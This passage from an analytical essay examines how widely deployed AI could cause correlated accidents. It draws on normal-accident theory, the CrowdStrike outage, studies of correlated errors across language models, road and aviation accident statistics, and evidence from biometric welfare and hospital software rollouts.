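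Obvious faults are closer to the lower figure and subtle ones to the higher. If a model slightly underestimates heart disease in older women, doctors may notice nothing until a statistician compares a year of outcomes. Using the model in more hospitals would shorten that time only if someone pooled their records. Without arrangements for sharing such information, each hospital has to discover the fault for itself. Few countries seem ready to share it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

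### Complexity and tight coupling

Some accidents happen even though no single part is faulty. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain in *Normal Accidents* why certain technologies have disasters even when their operators are careful. His explanation rests on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that no operator can foresee. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US health agency, Perrow thought a system with both properties becomes more likely to have a major accident over time, whatever its managers do about safety.

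He used "normal" to mean inherent in the system, so a normal accident can still be rare. A *Book Review* on an Ohio University website quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

AI in a benefits agency could have both properties. A language model might read claim forms, a second program set payments from the model's output, and a third recover overpayments. If the agency redesigns the form to ask for annual instead of monthly income and nobody updates the second program, the model will copy the new figure correctly, but the second program will treat claimants as having twelve times their actual income, and the third will demand money back. The coupling is tight if the demands go out the same night, and looser if a person reviews a sample each week before anything is posted, because there is time to catch the mistake.

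Perrow was sceptical of adding more safeguards, because each one makes the system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. An agency that installs a second AI model to check the first faces a milder version of this problem, because its staff may trust the check and review fewer cases themselves.

According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies Perrow's theory to AI, centralisation reduces complexity but tightens coupling, while decentralisation does the reverse. On that view, a single national platform would be easier to understand than a hundred local ones, but its faults would reach everyone faster.

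*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites an argument by Maas (2018) that even narrow AI applications are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, interact quickly, and have designers with goals besides safety. Maas also lists competitive racing as a factor, so the theory gives grounds for concern about both broad deployment and a race at the frontier. But one remedy drawn from the theory is to limit the use of AI in important social functions, which is the opposite of what AI Plus calls for.

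Perrow's theory is hard to test, since a plant that runs for thirty years without an accident doesn't contradict it. High-reliability theorists, who study organisations that run hazardous systems with few serious accidents, are more optimistic that good management can prevent them. Perrow's theory is probably most useful for deciding which deployments need attention. A tool that dispatches ambulances automatically is more tightly coupled than one that drafts meeting notes, because someone reads the notes before acting on them.

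### When every agency uses the same model

In a *monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same system. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists monoculture and cascading failures among the "diffusion effects" of AI, which nobody can predict by examining the model alone. These effects depend on who else is using the model and for what, so a developer's tests before release can't rule them out.

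If 10,000 agencies each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, about 100 agencies fail each year. The standard deviation is about 10, so a year with 150 failures would be extremely unlikely. If the agencies instead all depend on one component with a 1% chance of failing each year, and fail only when it fails, the average is still 100 failures a year, but in most years no agency fails, and about once in a hundred years all 10,000 fail together.

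Real cases fall between these extremes. For N agencies with failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the yearly total is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Even a very small correlation matters when N is large:

| Correlation between agencies | Average failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

Even when the average number of failures is the same, expected harm is probably higher if agencies fail together, because each failure does more damage when more agencies fail at once. When 100 agencies fail, they can borrow staff and equipment from the other 9,900, but when all 10,000 fail there is nobody to borrow from.

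The shared system's record is also misleading. The system has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, while the independent agencies would together have about 1,000 failures in that time. A government comparing the two records would probably choose the shared system.

A state might be right to use one developer's system across all its agencies. One developer serving 10,000 agencies can afford more testing than 10,000 small ones, and has to fix each fault only once. If this cuts the yearly chance that the shared system fails from 1% to 0.1%, the average falls from 100 agency failures a year to 10. All 10,000 agencies would still fail in the worst year, but that would happen about once in a thousand years instead of once in a hundred.

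### The CrowdStrike outage

The software failure of 19 July 2024 came close to the all-at-once case. The American security company CrowdStrike sells software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and receives frequent small updates about new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version released that February, in which a definitions file specified 21 inputs but the code supplied only 20. This mismatch did no harm at first because the company's tests and its first several updates of this type accepted any value for the 21st input. On 19 July a new update required a specific value for that input, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

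CrowdStrike sent out the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because many of the customers ran critical services.

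The best measurements of the outage's effects come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' public internet services to detect ransomware, so they had two weeks of earlier data for comparison. Of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including medical imaging and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services in the scans recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days, partly because staff had to repair each computer by hand. The researchers scanned the hospitals' networks only from outside, so they could not tell how many patients were harmed.

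CrowdStrike's product ran on under 1% of Windows machines but disrupted a third of the hospitals in the sample, so a count of devices would have given little warning of the damage. The fault was found quickly, but the update had reached millions of computers before anyone could react. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent these small updates to everyone at once. It later promised to stage them too. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging would not have helped if the fault had taken months to appear.

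The faulty file contained matching rules, not an AI model. The closest equivalent in AI would be a provider's change to a hosted model that thousands of agencies rely on. Some changes might stop the agencies' software from working, as in 2024. Others would leave the software running but make some answers worse, and could go unnoticed for much longer than 78 minutes.

### Shared blind spots

Agencies that run separate copies of the same model can face the same errors without losing service at the same time. The Chinese local governments that rushed to install DeepSeek's models could run them on their own machines, so a power cut in one city would not stop a model in another. But identical copies will tend to misread the same kinds of document. The resulting accidents would usually affect different people on different days, unless something like a new national form reached every office at the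 same time.

Shared errors can also repeatedly harm the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, both would wrongly reject 1% if their errors were independent. If both wrongly reject 4%, the measure is 4. The paper's component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often.

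Their experiments partly support it. On three datasets used in fairness research, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of an unchanged model led to more shared failures than retraining the model itself. If this also holds for today's much larger models, offices that use a standard model unchanged will share more errors than those that adapt it to their own work, though few offices have the skills to do that.

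A monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm usually gets its evaluators' first choice, because they judge independently and make different mistakes from the first firm's evaluators.

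Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better on average if neither had it. The problem disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking gives the two firms the two best candidates. The problem also arises only when the firms compete for the same people. Two hospitals that read different patients' scans do not, so the result has little bearing on most public services.

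Other researchers doubt that monoculture is so harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow common advice, and concludes that the overall risk in such markets does not seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rejects a quick analogy with crops that a single disease can wipe out, and questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same person. Both arguments are mainly about the quality and fairness of decisions, so they are less reassuring about events like the CrowdStrike outage, in which the shared system stops working altogether.

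### Whether a mix of models helps

A government could try to avoid shared errors by buying from several developers. This helps less when different models make the same mistakes, and most measurements suggest that their mistakes overlap a great deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

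The same researchers had 20 models rate 60 CVs. They simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. This difference overstates the models' shared error, because part of it must reflect real agreement about weak candidates.

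Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Nine independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. Because the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. Some items were ambiguous enough to divide the human judges too, but this explained little of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

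People's mistakes are correlated too, but apparently less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If that gap holds for other work, replacing many clerks with a few models will make mistakes more correlated, even if each model is more accurate than the clerks it replaces.

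Averages of this kind can hide the worst case. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The estimate is based on just 17 such failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, so even an exact correlation would not be enough to work out how bad the worst year could be for the 10,000 agencies.

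Mixing models does reduce the overlap somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one test, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model errs 10% of the time, this would cut shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would cut them to 2.0%. In the actual data, mixing families made little difference. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one way of reading the models' verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. On this evidence, an agency that wants one model to check another should care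 more about how accurate the models are than about who supplies them.

Two studies offer more encouraging evidence that models can fail in different ways. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better, but only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones when writing programs, although programs from the same model still tended to fail on the same inputs. Whether better models become more alike therefore seems to depend on the task. All these studies used test questions, so none measures how often real agencies would fail together.

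Using several suppliers also protects against outages, probably better than it protects against shared errors, because a bad update from one company does not crash another company's servers.

### Why "not frontier" is a moving limit

A country that stays behind the frontier can leave the discovery of new dangers to others, but the models it uses still become more capable over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets the biggest spenders reach higher performance with the same money. The leaders therefore tend to encounter a dangerous capability first, and many others acquire it later.

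Pilz and colleagues don't give a general estimate of the delay, but one of their examples suggests a rough figure. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind. A country that stayed two years behind would be using today's frontier capabilities in two years. It would therefore not fit the earlier estimate from Gan's figures, in which a country stops at one level of capability and its risk stays low.

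The delay can also be much shorter, as with the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. A weaker model can partly catch up by using more computation for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a small model from the Chinese Qwen family that matched a larger reasoning model this way. If a leading developer releases an open-weight model, the delay disappears, no matter how much others can spend on training.

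A delay is useful if people prepare during it. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. During this period, governments can make rules and developers can build defences, perhaps with the help of stronger models. This only works if the leader looks for the capability and tells others what it finds. Without rigorous testing, some dangers may become apparent only after a model is widely available. When the period ends, the capability has spread from a few laboratories with specialist staff to thousands of offices and companies, each of which can make its own mistakes with it.

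Older models have a safety advantage. Researchers have had time to study them, users have reported their faults, and an agency can learn from earlier users, which reduces its own step hazard. Wide use contributes to this advantage because it can reveal rare problems that may not appear in a few thousand trials.

The CrowdStrike fault shows that using a technology does not always reveal its faults. It went undetected on customers' computers for more than four months because nothing had triggered it, and each successful update gave the company more confidence in its checks. A model that has worked well for a year may likewise contain a fault that more use under the same conditions would not reveal, because it appears only when an agency changes its forms or gives the model a new task.

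Independent researchers can examine open-weight models more freely, which should help them find faults. A bad update from the developer also cannot reach every copy within an hour, because each user decides whether to install it. But faults are harder to correct once found. CrowdStrike could stop sending out its faulty file after 78 minutes. An open-weight developer could publish a corrected model just as quickly, but could not recall the faulty one. It would depend on every hospital, factory and city office to replace its own copy, and might not know who had one.

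Experience with a widely used system reduces the total number of accidents only if the accident rate falls faster than use grows. If use increases tenfold while the rate halves, there are five times as many accidents. Nobody yet has long enough records to say whether the rate for AI falls fast enough, but researchers can measure learning curves for cars, aircraft and other older technologies.

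## Accident statistics as earlier technologies spread

Researchers need long records of both accidents and use to find out whether accident rates have fallen faster than use has grown. Economists have good data on use. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

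The year in which a technology arrives is a poor guide to how much people later use it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate the two by plotting each country's use of a technology, such as its number of cars or tonnes of steel, on a logarithmic scale over time. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. It is shifted to the right for a country that starts later, by an amount called the adoption lag, and is lower for a country that uses the technology less, with the gap measuring adoption intensity.

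Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanised spindles to 6 for the internet. The lag was 36 years for cars and 26 for passenger aviation. Average intensity of use was 47% of the Western level, and for cars it was about 27%. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. A country can therefore have a technology for decades before most of its exposure to accident risk begins.

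Exposure can keep growing after the share of people who have a technology has levelled off. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that when adoption is measured by how intensively a technology is used, it does not follow the S-shaped curve that forecasters often assume, which flattens once nearly everyone has the technology.

Recent digital technologies seem to have arrived faster and been used more equally than earlier ones. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) estimate that the average lag for 4G mobile networks was two years, and that the intensity of their use in developing economies was 135% of the level in advanced ones. But they measure 4G by the number of people living within reach of a network, which, like China's penetration figures, is weak evidence of actual use.

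Jeffrey Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* explains why a government might care more about spreading AI than inventing it. AI is a general-purpose technology: it keeps improving, has uses across the economy and depends on further innovations in the industries that adopt it. Ding argues that countries gain most from such technologies by spreading them widely, whoever invents them. In his account, the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 by using machine tools in almost every branch of industry, rather than by dominating new sectors such as electricity and chemicals. He thought China was better at producing AI than at getting its firms to use it, partly because it had too few skilled practitioners.

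If Ding is right, a country that avoids wide use of a technology to prevent accidents may lose a lot economically. But Ding writes about productivity and national power, and Comin and his co-authors count machines and measure output. None of these works measures accidents.

### Smeed's law

The best-known attempt to relate accidents to the spread of a technology is Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*. Smeed compared road deaths in different countries and, using figures for 20 of them in 1938, arrived at this formula:

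D = 0.0003(np²)^(1/3)

D is the number of road deaths a year, n the number of vehicles and p the population. A country with 10 million people and 1 million vehicles would have about 1,390 road deaths a year. With 2 million vehicles it would have about 1,750, or 26% more. Deaths per 10,000 vehicles would fall by 37%, from 13.9 to 8.8.

If the number of vehicles is used to measure exposure, deaths per vehicle are a rough accident rate. In Smeed's formula, this rate falls by 37% each time the number of vehicles doubles, which isn't enough to keep annual deaths from rising.

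The law has a statistical weakness because its usual graph plots deaths per vehicle against vehicles per person, which puts the number of vehicles on both axes. Even if road deaths depended only on population, deaths per vehicle would fall as vehicles per person rose, and the graph would slope downwards without anyone driving more safely.

In *Road traffic intensity of GDP and the explanation of national peaks*, Gaudry and Fridstrøm (2023) re-estimated Smeed's formula for road deaths. A 1% increase in vehicles was associated with 0.41% more deaths in Smeed's older data, but with 0.06% fewer in data for 1965 to 1998. In the later data, deaths rose roughly in line with population. The old relationship broke down in the mid-1970s, when the formula began to predict far too many deaths in rich countries.

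Koren and Borsos (2009), in *GDP, vehicle ownership and fatality rate*, fitted a curve that can turn downwards to data from 139 countries in 2007:

D/P = a(N/P)e^(−bN/P)

Here N is vehicles and P is population. Deaths per 100,000 people first rise with vehicle ownership, at a rate set by a = 230, and then fall as safety improves, at a rate set by b = 4.4. The peak comes at 1/b, or about 0.23 vehicles per person. For a country of 10 million people, the two formulas give similar results at first and very different ones later:

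| Vehicles | Deaths a year, Smeed's law | Deaths a year, curve fitted to 2007 data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,390 | 1,480 |
| 2 million | 1,750 | 1,910 |
| 4 million | 2,210 | 1,580 |
| 8 million | 2,780 | 540 |

Someone with only the first two rows could not tell which formula was right. AI statistics are probably at a similar stage, so an early rise in accidents would not show that accidents will keep rising. The history of cars does not guarantee a fall either. Koren and Borsos stress that their trend is not a law of nature, and that countries followed it because of work on vehicles, roads, enforcement and education.

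### Why road deaths rise and then fall

*Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth* (Kopits and Cropper, 2003) covers 88 countries from 1963 to 1999. It breaks down road deaths per person into vehicles per person times deaths per vehicle. In poor countries, vehicles per person rose faster than deaths per vehicle fell, so deaths per person rose. In rich countries, deaths per vehicle fell faster than vehicles per person rose, so deaths per person fell. From the mid-1970s to the late 1990s, road deaths per person fell by 63% in Canada and rose by 243% in China.

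The estimated turning point was an income of about $8,600 per person in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power. This allows each region its own trend over time; if all countries share one trend, the estimate is about $6,100. Kopits and Cropper compared each country mainly with its own past. Simply comparing countries with each other would mean assuming that Indonesia would have Greece's road safety record when it became as rich as Greece.

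Driving became less deadly as countries grew richer, partly because people bought cars instead of motorcycles and governments built safer roads. The US National Academies add that congestion slows city traffic, which makes crashes less severe. Resources for the Future's *Declining Traffic Fatalities* credits less alcohol abuse and better medical care, both of which took deliberate spending.

Some of the improvement came from a change in who was at risk. Pedestrians make up a large share of road deaths in developing countries, and a person is less likely to die in a crash as a passenger than on foot. As more people travelled by car, deaths per vehicle fell. AI has no obvious equivalent, since using a chatbot at home doesn't make a patient any safer when a hospital model misreads their scan.

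The turning point also depends on which harm researchers count. *National road casualties and economic development* reports that in poorer countries, a 10% rise in national income goes with 7.9% more crashes and 3.1% more deaths. In richer countries, growth reduces deaths but not crashes or injuries. The severity of accidents seems to have fallen more than their frequency, so a government that counted only crashes might have seen no improvement.

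Road deaths peaked in 18 rich countries between 1970 and 1974, and 12 of those peaks came within 13 months. It's hard to see why so many would come so close together if each country had been learning from its own accidents at its own pace. Gaudry and Fridstrøm argue that these economies came to need less road traffic per unit of output as heavy production moved to poorer countries. If they are right, some of the accidents moved to poorer countries too, and the falling totals in rich countries overstate how much those countries learned.

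Governments that want to speed up adoption may learn most from comparing countries with similar numbers of vehicles per person but different incomes. Koren and Borsos sorted countries into groups, one of which contained nine countries, including Greece, Portugal and Estonia. This group had almost exactly as many vehicles per person as a group of 20 of the richest countries, but 58% of the income per person and 71% more road deaths per person. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because road deaths helped define the groups. Still, it suggests that adoption does more harm when it outpaces a country's ability to pay for safety.

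### Safer flights

Unlike the countries Smeed studied, airlines have reduced the number of accidents while traffic has grown. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports a fall each decade, so the accident rate must have fallen faster than flights increased. FlightGlobal (2023) quotes a Boeing executive as saying that accident rates fell by 45% over 20 years and fatal accidents by nearly 80%. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025, according to Airways' *IATA 2025 Safety Report*. That is a fall of about 38% in the fatal accident rate in nine years.

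Single years are much less informative than longer records. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, and Human Progress' *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025* quotes it as reporting a 60% fall in the fatal accident rate. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives IATA's count for the same year as eight, presumably because IATA includes different events. By IATA's figures, deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, largely because of two crashes. Even with nearly 40 million flights a year, the severity of accidents is hard to judge from a short record.

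### Why airliners are a special case

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) explains why he doesn't think the methods that made flying safe would do the same for reactors. A manager involved in Chinese infrastructure argued that they would at a forum on nuclear energy.

Regulators commonly require a critical airliner system to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. Testing one example for that long would take 114,000 years, so engineers instead install backups and multiply the probabilities of failure. If two systems each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. But the failures may not be independent. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. Airliners in service have turned out about as reliable as regulators said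 they would be, even though small errors of this kind should make the calculations worthless at such extreme levels of reliability.

Downer's explanation is that regulators don't really depend on the calculations. They look at how similar aircraft have performed over millions of flights and check that the changes in a new design will do no harm. Manufacturers help by changing little. They waited until air forces had flown with electronic controls and composite materials for decades before using either in airliners.

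Stable designs also let engineers accumulate lessons. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because stress fractures formed at the corners of their rectangular windows, a danger that pressure tests had missed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Most lessons are more specific. For example, engineers may learn how a certain pattern of rivets weakens in damp, salty air, but they can use that lesson only if the next aircraft has the same rivets.

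Concorde abandoned the usual airliner design for a new wing, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Only 14 aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash. That is more than 100 times the airlines' recent rate. A single crash is thin evidence, statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 9,000 flights and one in 2 million. Even the lower rate is higher than today's average, though airliners of Concorde's time were also less safe than today's.

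Reactors are more like Concorde than like ordinary airliners. The world had about 400 in 2011. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be about a tenth of what regulators need to confirm the reliability they require. The reactors also differ in type and generation, and engineers adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts elsewhere said those designs had little bearing on their own plants. Downer points out that, by the same logic, accident-free years at other plants have little bearing either. One estimate he cites is one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, or one every seven or eight years for 400 reactors.

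Aviation also offers some evidence for redesign. Airbus' *Accident Rates* compares the latest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from flying outside safe limits, with the generation before. The newer jets had 91% fewer fatal accidents per flight from loss of control, across 293 million flights. Airbus sells these aircraft, and pilot training may have improved too, but the difference is large. The result fits Downer's account reasonably well, since military aircraft had used electronic controls for a long time before airliners did. New technology can make a system safer if people have already found its faults in a setting where they accept more risk.

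### How far these lessons apply to AI

People learn how a stable design fails by using it repeatedly, and rapid redesign makes some of that knowledge obsolete. At first sight, this learning should be much easier with AI than with nuclear power, because each model handles so many cases. To be 95% confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 100,000, an agency would need about 300,000 consecutive cases without one. An agency that decides 10 million claims a year would process that many in 11 days.

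The agency also has to identify wrong decisions before the model changes. If wrongful refusals come to light only on appeal, six months later, and the agency replaces its model every three months, it will learn about each model's errors only after it has stopped using that model. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models makes this more likely.

Some experience does carry over from one AI model to the next. Successive language models often share a basic architecture, as successive airliners share an airframe, and developers can retest a new model for old faults. But a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody thought to check, so it's unclear how well one model's record predicts the next one's. Lessons about the safeguards around a model should last longer. Seat belts and ambulances save lives whatever car people drive, and a rule that a person must review every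 large benefit cut would be useful with any model.

A state pursuing a diffusion strategy could take advantage of this by having agencies replace their models less often, even as more agencies adopt them. Open-weight models make that easier, because an agency can run the same version for years. But the agency also keeps any faults it hasn't found, and may miss out on a safer successor.

Poor reporting is a bigger obstacle. Investigators may search the ocean floor for years to explain an airline crash, but most countries still lack stable arrangements even for reporting AI incidents. Kopits and Cropper could tolerate some missing data because the trend in a country's road deaths is still correct if the country always records the same share of them. AI incident reporting is only now developing, so the share of accidents that governments record will probably rise. Official counts could then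 go up for years while the true accident rate fell.

Cars also spread more slowly than AI is meant to under AI Plus, whose targets fall due in 2027 and 2030. People mostly bought cars by choice and over decades, as their incomes grew, and the same growth paid for better roads and hospitals. A target can lead a county hospital to adopt AI well before it can afford anyone who knows how to check it, and the nine countries with many cars but modest incomes suggest that this kind of gap leads to more deaths. But a government that can order adoption can also order incident reporting and safety checks, and governments were responsible for part of the fall in road deaths.

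These records also come from technologies that mostly fail one vehicle at a time, so they are a poor guide to failures that hit thousands of users together or to a catastrophe at a frontier laboratory. When a whole type of aircraft proves unsafe, regulators can withdraw it. After the Paris crash in 2000, they grounded every Concorde for more than a year until engineers had modified it. They could do this because there were few Concordes and everyone knew where they were.

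## Trials and before-and-after studies of large rollouts

Road and flight statistics cover decades in which vehicles, infrastructure and incomes all changed, so they can't isolate the effect of a rollout. A randomised trial can, because chance decides who gets the new system first, and researchers can compare them with people who don't have it yet. A before-and-after study is weaker, since anything else that changed at the same time might explain the result. Researchers have used both designs to study large deployments of biometric identification, hospital software and medical AI, some compulsory and some very fast.

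### Biometric checks on food rations

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. Some shopkeepers record sales that never happened and sell the grain elsewhere. To stop this, the state of Jharkhand required customers to prove their identity, usually with a fingerprint checked against Aadhaar, the national biometric ID system. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) found that corruption fell during the reforms, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

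The government first introduced the fingerprint requirement, in a random order across an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. According to the economists' 2020 working paper, the requirement alone did not reduce leakage. It made buying grain slightly more costly for the average customer, and people who had not previously registered an ID lost about 10% of their benefits. Officials then began using the shops' electronic sales records to subtract unsold grain from the next delivery. Leakage fell sharply, but shopkeepers who had already sold that grain illegally had too little left for real customers.

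The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Ideas for India) that summaries of the study wrongly suggested it had experimental evidence of reduced leakage. Their objection has merit, because leakage fell only after officials began adjusting deliveries, and that change had no random comparison group. The evidence of losses among people without a registered ID is stronger because it comes from the randomised part of the study.

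A fall in the official figures for grain handed out could reflect success or harm, because the total drops both when a fictitious customer is removed from the records and when a real one goes home with nothing. The researchers had to survey households to find out which had happened.

A biometric reform in Andhra Pradesh turned out better. In *Building State Capacity*, the same economists report a trial that randomised the rollout of "Smartcards" across 158 sub-districts with 19 million people. The cards covered pensions and wages from a public employment programme. Wages arrived faster, more predictably and with less corruption, and people did not lose access to the programme. The rollout was incomplete, so many recipients still got their money without a biometric check. This would make the reform look worse if it were judged by its penetration rate, but it probably protected people whose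 card or fingerprint didn't work.

### Electronic ordering in children's hospitals

With *computerised order entry*, doctors order drugs and tests on a computer instead of on paper. In 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed such a system throughout the hospital in six days, hoping to reduce errors and deaths. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) covers 1,942 children whom other hospitals transferred there. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 (2.80%) died. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 (6.57%) died. At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died.

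After adjusting for other differences between the two groups, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison hospital, and five months don't cover a full year of seasonal illness, so something other than the software may have contributed.

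The suspected cause was delayed treatment, which is most dangerous for children who need care at once. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Computerized order entry system associated with increased pediatric mortality*, doctors spent longer entering orders, and staff had more trouble getting drugs, which the hospital now kept in its central pharmacy. An earlier study at the same hospital had found that the system significantly reduced harm from drugs, so anyone who looked only at that result would have judged the system a success.

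Seattle Children's Hospital installed a system from the same company, Cerner, in 2003, after its staff had consulted their colleagues in Pittsburgh. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) reports that, unlike Pittsburgh, Seattle used standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in emergencies, and stressed that doctors and nurses still had to talk face to face. Deaths in its intensive care unit did not change over the next 13 months.

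At another Cerner customer, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California, the adjusted death rate fell by 20%, with a confidence interval of 0.8% to 40%, so the true improvement could have been very small. Christopher Longhurst, the hospital's chief medical information officer, and his colleagues compared about 80,000 discharges before November 2007 with 17,000 afterwards. Longhurst credited careful planning, but California Healthline's *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds* notes that changes in staffing and workflow may also have helped.

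Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE* describes the California switch as also "big-bang", with the whole hospital changing at once, so speed does not explain why California did better than Pittsburgh. But California switched later and, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*, could draw on the experience of several children's hospitals with the same supplier, including Pittsburgh. The studies also covered different patients. Longhurst's team counted nearly everyone in the hospital, so their average could hide a rise in deaths among transferred children.

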